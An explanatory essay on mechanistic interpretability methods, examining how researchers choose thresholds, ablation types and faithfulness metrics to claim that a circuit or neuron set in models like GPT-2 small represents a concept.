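# Thresholds for deciding when a circuit or neuron set represents a concept

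## What it takes to say that part of a network represents a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its findings are often claims that some part of a network represents a concept or carries out a task. The part may be a single unit, a group of units, or a set of connected components. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red".

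To decide whether part of a network represents a concept, researchers measure something continuous, such as how much worse the network performs when they disable that part. They then choose a threshold, which is how large the measurement must be before they say that it does. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their proposed evaluation scheme may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration.

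### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

An English speaker would finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by adding "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, arrives at that word. Researchers still use this task, including in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same model.

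GPT-2 small turns each word into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A neuron is a unit of the network with one activation for each word. A neuron with high activations on "Mary" and "John" and activations near zero elsewhere would be a candidate for representing the concept of a name. A neuron set is a group of neurons that a researcher claims represents one concept. Attention heads are larger components that move information between positions in the sentence, and GPT-2 small has twelve of them in each of its twelve layers. Some of them copy "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end, where the model predicts the next word. It does this by giving every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities with a fixed formula.

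A network's computational graph shows its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as arrows. A circuit is a part of this graph, or subgraph, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. At its core, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-Inhibition Heads turn attention away from the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

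Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for other units. They train a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent the network's activations with a few active units out of many and to rebuild the activations from those units. Each of these units is called an SAE feature. For example, one feature might be active only on a name that has already appeared in the sentence.

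To find out what any of these parts does, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, such as whether the first or the second name is the recipient. Or the researcher can intervene. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with a value from another input, and measures the change in the output. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar and remove the information about who gave and who received. Activation patching is the version that takes its replacement value from a run on a different input, say the same sentence with other names. In both cases the effect of a component *S* is a difference:

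effect(*S*) = score of the intact network − score of the network with *S* replaced

Running one intervention per component is slow in a large network. Attribution scores estimate how much a component or connection contributes to the output, and the faster kinds do this by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to an activation by the amount the intervention would change that activation. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task when everything outside it is ablated.

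### Readable, used, specific

The claim that the Name Mover Heads represent the recipient could mean that the recipient's identity can be read from the heads' activations, that the network uses those activations to produce the answer, or that only these heads carry the information. There can be excellent evidence for one of these claims even when the next is false.

Readability is the weakest requirement. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". In the broadest sense they describe, any internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. Many researchers also require the information to be in a format that something downstream could plausibly use. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view,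 but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later visual areas hold it in a form that a simple weighted sum can pick out. Whether information counts as readable therefore depends on the decoder, so a threshold on probe accuracy means little without a description of the probe.

Probe accuracy measures only how well a property can be read from a network's activations. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues point out, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also have detected something merely correlated with the property, or it may have had enough capacity to learn the answers on its own. Control tasks with random labels check for this last problem.

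Showing that a network uses the information in one of its parts requires intervening on that part. Neuroscientists accept that one area of the monkey's visual cortex represents the direction of motion largely because, as Baker and colleagues recount, stimulating or silencing it changes the monkey's decisions about motion. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) defines a part of a model as representing a concept if it both becomes active on instances of the concept and, when removed or manipulated, removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

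An intervention can fail to detect that a network uses a part. Wang and colleagues replaced only what each Name Mover Head sends directly to the output, holding the other heads fixed, and the logit difference (Mary's logit minus John's) fell sharply. When they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once and let the rest of the network respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. A researcher who had only the second result would probably have concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter. But the second experiment measures whether the network can do without these heads, which may be possible even if the network always uses them when they are intact.

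The third claim, specificity, requires comparisons with other components and other behaviours. A large effect from ablating 26 heads is weak evidence about those heads if ablating 26 others would do as much damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of components of the same size as a control. They also propose dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on that behaviour and a list of control behaviours, since a component whose ablation damages every behaviour is a poor candidate for representing the recipient in particular.

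Faithfulness does not establish specificity. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on the task, and that their circuit alone comes within 0.46 of it. They also built a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and a group of heads that push against the right answer, which comes within 0.1. The simpler circuit is more faithful even though it omits heads that the network demonstrably falls back on. The reason is clearer in a hypothetical network with two identical circuits running in parallel, each sufficient to produce the answer. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but would be only half of the mechanism.

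*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions using a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If an intervention induces refusal, they can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result justifies a claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, and in discussing circuits, the paper calls an ablation effect "not yet a unique localisation". Identifiability is the question of whether any available evidence could single out one explanation.

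Showing that a network uses a part may not settle what that part represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at prey, but they still debate what exactly the region represents, as Baker and colleagues note.

Philosophers add a requirement that interpretability thresholds rarely test. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) asks for information and use, roughly the first two claims above, and also requires that an activation representing a property be able to misrepresent it. For example, if a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, we might want to explain this by saying that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, and that explanation needs an internal state that can be wrong. An experiment on the Mary and John circuit comes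 close to showing such an error. Since the circuit detects repeated names, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary a second time. GPT-2 small then rated John more likely than Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. With a control sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit and that they do not fully understand the failure. Still, an error predicted in advance and tested against a control is better evidence about what a circuit represents than a faithfulness score one point higher.

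### Turning a score into a yes or no

A threshold turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. If each attention head has a score *s* and the cutoff is τ, the researcher counts a head as part of the circuit when *s* ≥ τ. This rule can admit a head that has no part in the behaviour, a false positive, or leave out one that does, a false negative. For a given set of scores, raising τ can only remove false positives and add false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better score. Whether excluding a head is an error also depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by their effect after the knockout, and a cutoff on scores from the intact network could easily exclude them. That would be an error if the claim concerns every head able to carry the name, but arguably correct if it concerns the heads that normally do.

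We can use a statistical test to set τ and control the rate of false positives. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The null hypothesis is the default assumption, here that the coin is fair. The null distribution gives the probability of each count of heads if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in about 2.8% of runs of 100 tosses, so p is about 0.028. If we call a coin biased whenever p is below 0.05, we will mislabel at most one fair coin in twenty.

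The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which would also depend on how common biased coins are. It also doesn't measure how biased the coin is, which is the effect size, here ten percentage points above an even split. With more tosses, a smaller bias can produce the same p-value. A coin that lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 has a p-value of about 0.023, almost the same as before, with a tenth of the effect. If it keeps landing heads 51% of the time for 100,000 tosses, p drops below one in a billion, though the coin is no more biased. The American Statistical Association included both warnings in the six principles that Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists, along with the advice that no scientific conclusion should rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate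 school* recommends reporting the effect size and its range of uncertainty instead of only whether the result is significant.

A null hypothesis of zero effect is too easy to reject in a large sample, because even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* raises this problem for large medical databases. The problem is worse in interpretability research, where test sentences take almost no effort to produce. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them, and with that many, a head that changes the logit difference by a hundredth of a logit could well differ "significantly" from zero.

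A harder test compares the candidate with other parts of the same network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes a test that compares the candidate circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits, which are subgraphs drawn at random under stated rules. A possible null hypothesis is that the candidate is less faithful than 90% of those random circuits. The test draws a sample of them, counts how often the candidate is less faithful, and rejects the null hypothesis if that count is too low to be plausible under it. Adding test sentences no longer guarantees a pass, because it makes the random circuits' scores more precise too, but the result now depends on which random circuits one draws.

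In other tests, Shi and colleagues reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the circuit performs as well as the full model. A small p-value is then evidence against the circuit.

A cutoff also needs a unit. On the same sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, ranks Mary above John 99.3% of the time, and gives "Mary" an average probability of 49%. It would pass a cutoff of 90% on the second measure and fail it on the third. The logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing that logits are logarithmic. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues make the circuit's shortfall of 0.46 easier to interpret by dividing it by 3.56 and reporting that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

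Even when a score has a unit, interpreting it requires a comparison. To check that the Name Mover Heads really copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the activations for single names through each head's output weights and counted how often the same name came out among the top five words. The Name Mover Heads scored above 95%, which is informative because the average head scored under 20%. The strictest comparison is a null baseline, the scores a method gives where the claimed mechanism is absent by construction.

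"Interpretability in the Wild" checked its circuit for superfluous heads. It counted a head as contributing if removing it, after removing some chosen set of other heads, changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value, about 0.04 logits. All the heads in the circuit passed. But the test allowed a different set for each head, chosen to bring out its effect, and the paper does not report, for comparison, what heads outside the circuit would score under the same search.

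## Cutoffs on attribution scores

Wang and colleagues found their 26 attention heads by hand, through many patching experiments. Newer methods automate the search by scoring every edge (a connection between two components in the computational graph) and keeping those that pass a cutoff. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Automated methods have returned circuits ranging from one edge to several thousand, depending largely on the cutoff chosen.

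### From prompts to a circuit

Most of these methods start with pairs of prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that changes the detail the behaviour depends on. In the Mary and John task, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with a third name, so that the sentence no longer favours Mary over John. For each pair, the method estimates the effect of patching each edge's corrupted activation into the clean run. It then averages each edge's estimates over all the pairs and ranks the edges by the absolute value of the average, largest first.

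A selection rule then removes some edges from the list. The program also removes any remaining edges that no longer connect to both the input and the output. Finally, the researcher runs the network with all edges outside the circuit fixed at their corrupted activations, to see whether the circuit still produces the behaviour.

An early automated method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), tests edges one at a time instead of ranking them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the whole graph and work backwards from the output. At each component they try corrupting each incoming edge and compare the resulting probabilities with the full model's. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They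 delete the edge for good if

*D*(model ‖ circuit without the edge) − *D*(model ‖ circuit) < τ

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. But this rule limits the increase in divergence from each deletion, not the total, so a thousand deletions could leave the circuit almost 1,000τ away from the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead compares the total divergence after each deletion with τ, which does cap the total. The same τ can therefore be lenient in one paper and strict in another.

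In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges for this task, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But in the Mary and John task, it found the heads that push against the right answer only when Conmy and colleagues made the cutoff τ very small.

ACDC is slow because each test needs its own run of the network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all the edges with two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes slopes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, define the score of an edge with activation *e* as

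score = (*e*(corrupted) − *e*(clean)) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

where *L* is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and the slope ∂*L*/∂*e* comes from the clean run. The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at that slope all the way to the corrupted activation. This is often false. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of actually patching each edge and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with the scores overestimating the effects about twofold. EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, so a poor estimate of each effect can produce a decent ranking. But a cutoff that makes sense for true patching effects, say a tenth of a logit, has no such meaning for EAP scores.

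EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the error by measuring the slope at several points. It moves the input from corrupted to clean in *K* equal steps and averages the slopes:

score = (*a*(clean) − *a*(corrupted)) · (1/*K*) Σ ∂*M*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the edge's activation, *M* is the output measure, and the sum runs over the steps. (The sign is the reverse of EAP's, which makes no difference after taking absolute values.) Averaging treats every step equally, even if most of the change in activation happens in one step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, construct a case where this ranks two branches in the wrong order. The activation on one branch changes by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the slope is 1, then 0, then 1. The true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets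 10/9. The second branch has a true effect of 1 and a score of 1, so EAP-IG ranks the weaker branch first. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in that step and gets both effects right.

### Three rules for the same list

Different cutoff rules can keep different numbers of edges from the same network. Suppose seven edges have attribution scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, which add up to 1. A fixed cutoff of 0.07 keeps four edges, and a top-three rule keeps three. A rule that keeps the largest edges until they account for at least 95% of the total keeps six, because the first five reach only 0.91.

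If every score halves, perhaps because the researcher chose prompts on which the model is less confident, the fixed cutoff keeps two edges, while the other rules keep the same edges as before. But a fixed cutoff can return an empty circuit, which is correct when no edge matters, whereas "top three" returns three edges even when the scores are pure noise.

The percentage rule is sensitive to the long tail of small scores in a real network. Adding 32,000 edges that score 0.0001 each to the seven above raises the total by 3.2, and reaching 95% then takes about 29,900 of these small edges.

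Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, use a percentage cutoff. Each graph traces one answer back through features similar to SAE features. The pruning step adds up each node's influence on the output along all paths, ranks the nodes by influence, and by default keeps the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges the same way at 98%. On the list of seven edges, an 80% cutoff would keep four and a 98% cutoff would keep all seven.

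### How researchers justify the value

One way to justify a cutoff is to show that it recovers a circuit people already trust. Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues try a range of cutoffs and count how many edges of a hand-found circuit each one recovers, and how many other edges it includes. This assumes the hand-found circuit is correct. The one for the Mary and John task has 1,041 edges at this level of detail, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. The method also doesn't help choose a cutoff for a behaviour nobody has studied yet.

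A circuit that closely matches a hand-found one may still not work. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, looked for the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components of the hand-found Mary and John circuit. That circuit's faithfulness was 0%, and the equivalent Greater-Than circuit's was 51%. A few missing edges can break a circuit. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), the paper attributes one EAP circuit's poor performance largely to a single missing edge near the input.

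Researchers also fix a circuit's size in advance, which makes circuits easier to compare. Wu and colleagues used about 5.2% of all edges for one set of models. But a size that is large enough for one method may be far too small for another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges as ACDC's recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

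A faithfulness target at least ties the cutoff to what the circuit can do. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues enlarged their circuits until the average gap from perfect faithfulness fell below 0.2. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the circuit still missed this target at 6,000 edges, the largest size they tried and nearly a fifth of the network. Faithfulness also does not always improve as a circuit grows. On one agreement prompt, the gap was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 with more. Wu and colleagues attribute such extremes mainly to division by a tiny number on prompts where the full model hardly prefers either verb. They suggest also recording the worst gap at any larger size, which would keep a researcher from stopping at a size where the gap happens to be low.

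The remaining justification is convention, such as a software library's default settings or Anthropic's 80% and 98%. I think defaults have some value because nobody tuned them to the result at hand, but they provide no estimate of how many selected edges are false positives.

### Scoring every size at once

Benchmarks can avoid choosing a cutoff. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, did not want the threshold to affect their comparisons. They take each method's ranking, build circuits at ten sizes from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and plot faithfulness *f* against the share of edges *k*. On their scale, *f* is 0 for a fully ablated network and 1 for the full model. They then compute two areas:

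CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that adopted two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds edges that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuits reproduce the model's behavior, including its faults.

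As a check, Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score. The resulting circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, while EAP-IG's main version ranged from 0.00 to 0.22. With these ten sizes, a method gets a CMD of 0.75 if its circuits recover nothing until they include every edge.

The areas are a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits. Because *k* is on a linear scale, circuits with more than half the edges account for half the score, and those with less than 1% account for about a hundredth. A method that recovered nothing at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the edges, and everything from 1% upwards, would have a CMD of 0.0065. That rounds to 0.01, among the best results in the benchmark. ACDC's 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than has about 0.2% of the edges, well inside the range that has little effect on the score.

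Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, which gave them a correct answer to check rankings against. They measured how often an edge in the circuit outranks an edge outside it, which again requires no cutoff. The best method scored 0.81, random scores got 0.44, and exact patching of each edge got 0.28. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of its low score. But patching edges one by one also misses how they act together, so more accurate scores for individual edges need not produce a better circuit.

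Integrating over circuit sizes works for comparing methods, which is the benchmark's purpose. Identifying the circuit's edges still requires picking a point on the curve and deciding whether to include edges that hurt performance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding such edges, because their high absolute scores bring them into the circuit early and lower its faithfulness.

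### How much the selected edges change

If a cutoff picks out a real mechanism, it should select roughly the same edges when the researcher repeats the analysis with slightly different prompts. Researchers usually measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a cutoff keeps the top three edges, and the third and fourth edges, which scored 0.12 and 0.08, swap places in the second analysis. The two selections share two edges out of four in total, so the Jaccard index is 0.5. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that each shares 89% of its edges with the other.

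Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three models and three tasks. For the bootstrap test they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard indices were 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases, with large differences between models and tasks:

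| Task and model | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
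| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small on the agreement task passes, with a perfect score. This is probably because the circuit is so small, since nearly every configuration in a separate comparison of settings returned a one-edge circuit for that model and task. A stability threshold should therefore be paired with a faithfulness requirement, because otherwise a method can pass by returning a circuit with almost no edges.

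The bootstrap figures may exaggerate the problem. Bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing new data, yet it changed the circuits far more than new data did. The bootstrapped circuits also matched the full model less closely. On the Mary and John task with Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with it on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. I suspect that the two experiments differed in more than the resampling, and that some of the instability comes from circuits too inaccurate to be useful.

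Part of the cause is that an edge's true effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If the edge above that scored 0.08 also has a standard deviation of 0.08, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.008, so it would fall below the cutoff of 0.07 in roughly one dataset out of ten. A real circuit has many edges this close to the cutoff.

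Changing the method's settings can alter the circuit more than changing the data does. For Greater-Than on the Llama-Instruct model, Méloux and colleagues compared a 28-edge circuit with a 10-edge one that they obtained by taking the median score across prompts instead of the sum, and by patching in corrupted activations instead of averages. The Jaccard index was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges, although the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often (19% and 20% of prompts). The choice of which edges to exclude was more consistent. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small, with all the settings varying, only 464 edges ever appeared, and just seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

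Better attribution scores can make circuits vary less when the prompts are resampled. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit from each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they were not consistently more faithful.

The effect of rewording prompts is harder to fix. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, written in many sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups of templates with almost no overlap between the groups. The high paraphrase scores in the table don't necessarily contradict this, because they compare circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can hide differences between individual prompts. In one case, Wu and colleagues applied the circuit from "The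 senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The two prompts' circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. With the borrowed circuit, the model's preference for the correct verb form fell from 0.12 to −0.22, which means it favoured the wrong form.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes in its conference abstract that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible. The claim is weaker in the full paper's abstract ("may be challenging"), but the full paper's conclusion again suggests that it is impossible. The weaker claim is closer to what a few dozen templates can establish. A researcher who averages scores over several templates and applies one cutoff may get a mixture of circuits. An edge that is essential for one template can also miss the cutoff, because it does nothing in the other templates and they lower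 its average score.

### Keeping the edges that recur

Instability can be used to select the circuit instead of being measured afterwards. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run includes or excludes each component, which may be a neuron or an edge. If the share of runs that include a component is confidently above a threshold *t*, the component goes into the circuit. If the share that exclude it is above *t*, it stays out. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

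The votes support a mathematical guarantee about changes to the dataset. Let *p* be the probability of deleting each example, and suppose someone adds, removes or replaces *r* examples. With probability *p^r*, the random deletion removes all the edited examples and the edit makes no difference. So *r* edits can lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p^r*. A component that starts above *t* keeps a majority as long as

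*p^r* ≥ 1.5 − *t*

For images, Anani and colleagues use a deletion probability of *p* = 0.6 and a vote threshold of *t* = 0.95 by default, which covers a single edit. Raising *t* to 1 would still cover only one. Covering more edits requires deleting more data. With *p* = 0.99, the method would cover 59 edits, but each run would use only about 1% of the examples.

The mathematics guarantees only that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same, with 99.9% confidence in the estimated votes. The paper states its theorem more strongly, as a guarantee that the decision about each certified component stays the same, which does not follow. Suppose a method selects a neuron whenever at least one of six particular images survives the deletion. With a deletion probability of *p* = 0.6, this happens 95.3% of the time, so the neuron passes the 95% threshold. Replacing one of those images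 with an irrelevant one lowers the figure to 92.2%. The neuron still has a large majority, but the method now abstains.

On GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues found smaller circuits than ordinary EAP-IG did. They reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% on the Mary and John task, and with 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. They chose *p* and *t* separately for each language task and reported the best configuration, so some of the reduction may come from tuning.

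On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, their certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, the uncertified ones 60%, and the full network 7%. These image results should be read more cautiously, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the circuit recognises crocodiles.

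The guarantee also does not cover the underlying method, which has its own cutoff, usually a top percentage of components. Changing that percentage can change the certified circuit. If the method consistently selects an edge because of a spurious feature, such as a background that appears in nearly all the photographs, the edge will still win the vote.

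## How large an ablation effect must be

An attribution score estimates the effect of an intervention. Once researchers have selected a candidate circuit or neuron set, they can measure that effect directly with either of two tests. A necessity test ablates only the candidate, and performance should fall if the behaviour depends on it. A sufficiency test measures faithfulness by keeping the candidate and ablating everything else. Performance should hold up if the candidate can produce the behaviour alone.

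A candidate circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, or the reverse. If two identical circuits run in parallel, each is sufficient but not necessary. A component that keeps all activations at a usable scale would be necessary for almost every task but sufficient for none.

Some researchers run the sufficiency test backwards, starting from a corrupted prompt and patching in the candidate's activations from the clean one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that information from the clean prompt can then also travel along connections outside the circuit. A circuit with missing edges could therefore pass this version and fail the usual one.

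### Recovery above a floor

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. This simple ratio assumes that a network with everything ablated would score zero, which depends on the replacement values. Normalised recovery measures the floor instead of assuming it:

recovery = (circuit − corrupted) / (full − corrupted)

Here "corrupted" is the score of the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit has 3.0. The simple ratio is 86%. If the corrupted score is 2.0, the circuit recovers 1.0 of a possible 1.5, or 67%. If the replacement activations favour the wrong name and the corrupted score is −0.5, the circuit recovers 3.5 of a possible 4.0, or 88%. A researcher with a cutoff of 80% would reject the circuit in the second case and accept it in the other two, though neither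 the circuit's score nor the full model's changes.

On a real task, the floor, meaning the accuracy left after every activation is replaced, can depend heavily on the replacements used. In the Sports Players task, the language model Pythia-2.8B names the sport of a famous athlete, with three possible answers. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the activations with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance level. When they took the replacements from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations carry a signal for a wrong answer. If the full model were always right, a circuit with 50% accuracy would recover 25% of the gap between the floor and the full model using the first floor, and 50% using the second.

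The same correction applies to necessity tests. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, divides the drop in accuracy by the largest drop possible:

relative drop = (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance)

An ablation that lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on a two-way choice removes half of the network's advantage over guessing, which would get 50%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the ratios (75% and 200%) is 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher percentages on the same circuit by dividing first. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit's score varied widely between prompts, with a few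 outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit can pass a threshold on average while matching the model poorly on many prompts.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation is the simplest of the three methods, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and a network that wasn't trained on such activations may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Zero ablation removes both what is constant across the prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next, and what varies, such as which name. Mean ablation and resampling ablation (which takes its values from another prompt) remove only what varies.

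Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested some of the published circuits. For the Mary and John circuit, faithfulness was lower with resampling than with mean ablation. It was also lower when they ablated at every word position than when they ablated only at positions outside the circuit's specification. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median was well over 100% when they also kept track of word positions. That version most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, because their circuit specifies both edges and positions. Including more prompts in the average also raised faithfulness.

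Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. The Docstring circuit, from a small model that fills in argument names in Python documentation, did much better when its edges were mean-ablated than when they were resampled. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads, and Miller and colleagues suggest they might have trusted the circuit much less if they had resampled edges. The Sports Players circuit went from high accuracy under mean ablation to 0% under resampling. This does not refute its discoverers, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the full circuit.

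The type of ablation can determine whether a connection belongs in a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network whose weights come from a program that computes the proportion of x's so far in a string. One of its connections carries only each character's position. This information is the same in every string, so resampling leaves it intact and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection must be included. Three discovery methods that used resampling appeared to make mistakes when scored against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three were perfect when scored against the resampling circuit.

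The ablation method partly defines the task. A researcher should use zero ablation if the Mary and John circuit is meant to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it is meant to cover only the choice between the names. A cutoff such as "at least 80% faithful" has no fixed meaning until the researcher has chosen an ablation method.

### When the more faithful circuit is worse

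If the ablation method changes scores, it may also change which of two circuits scores higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components, so that neither could score higher by being larger. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. They then tested each circuit on another 100 prompts, counting how often it gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, they counted any later year as correct. A pair is misranked if the circuit with better faithfulness does worse on this second test.

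In the first experiment, they made the candidates by replacing part of a published circuit, from one component to three quarters of them, with components chosen at random. They then varied the ablation used to compute the faithfulness score and kept the reference measure fixed. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs. In the Acronym task, the model works out the letters of an acronym.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
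|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
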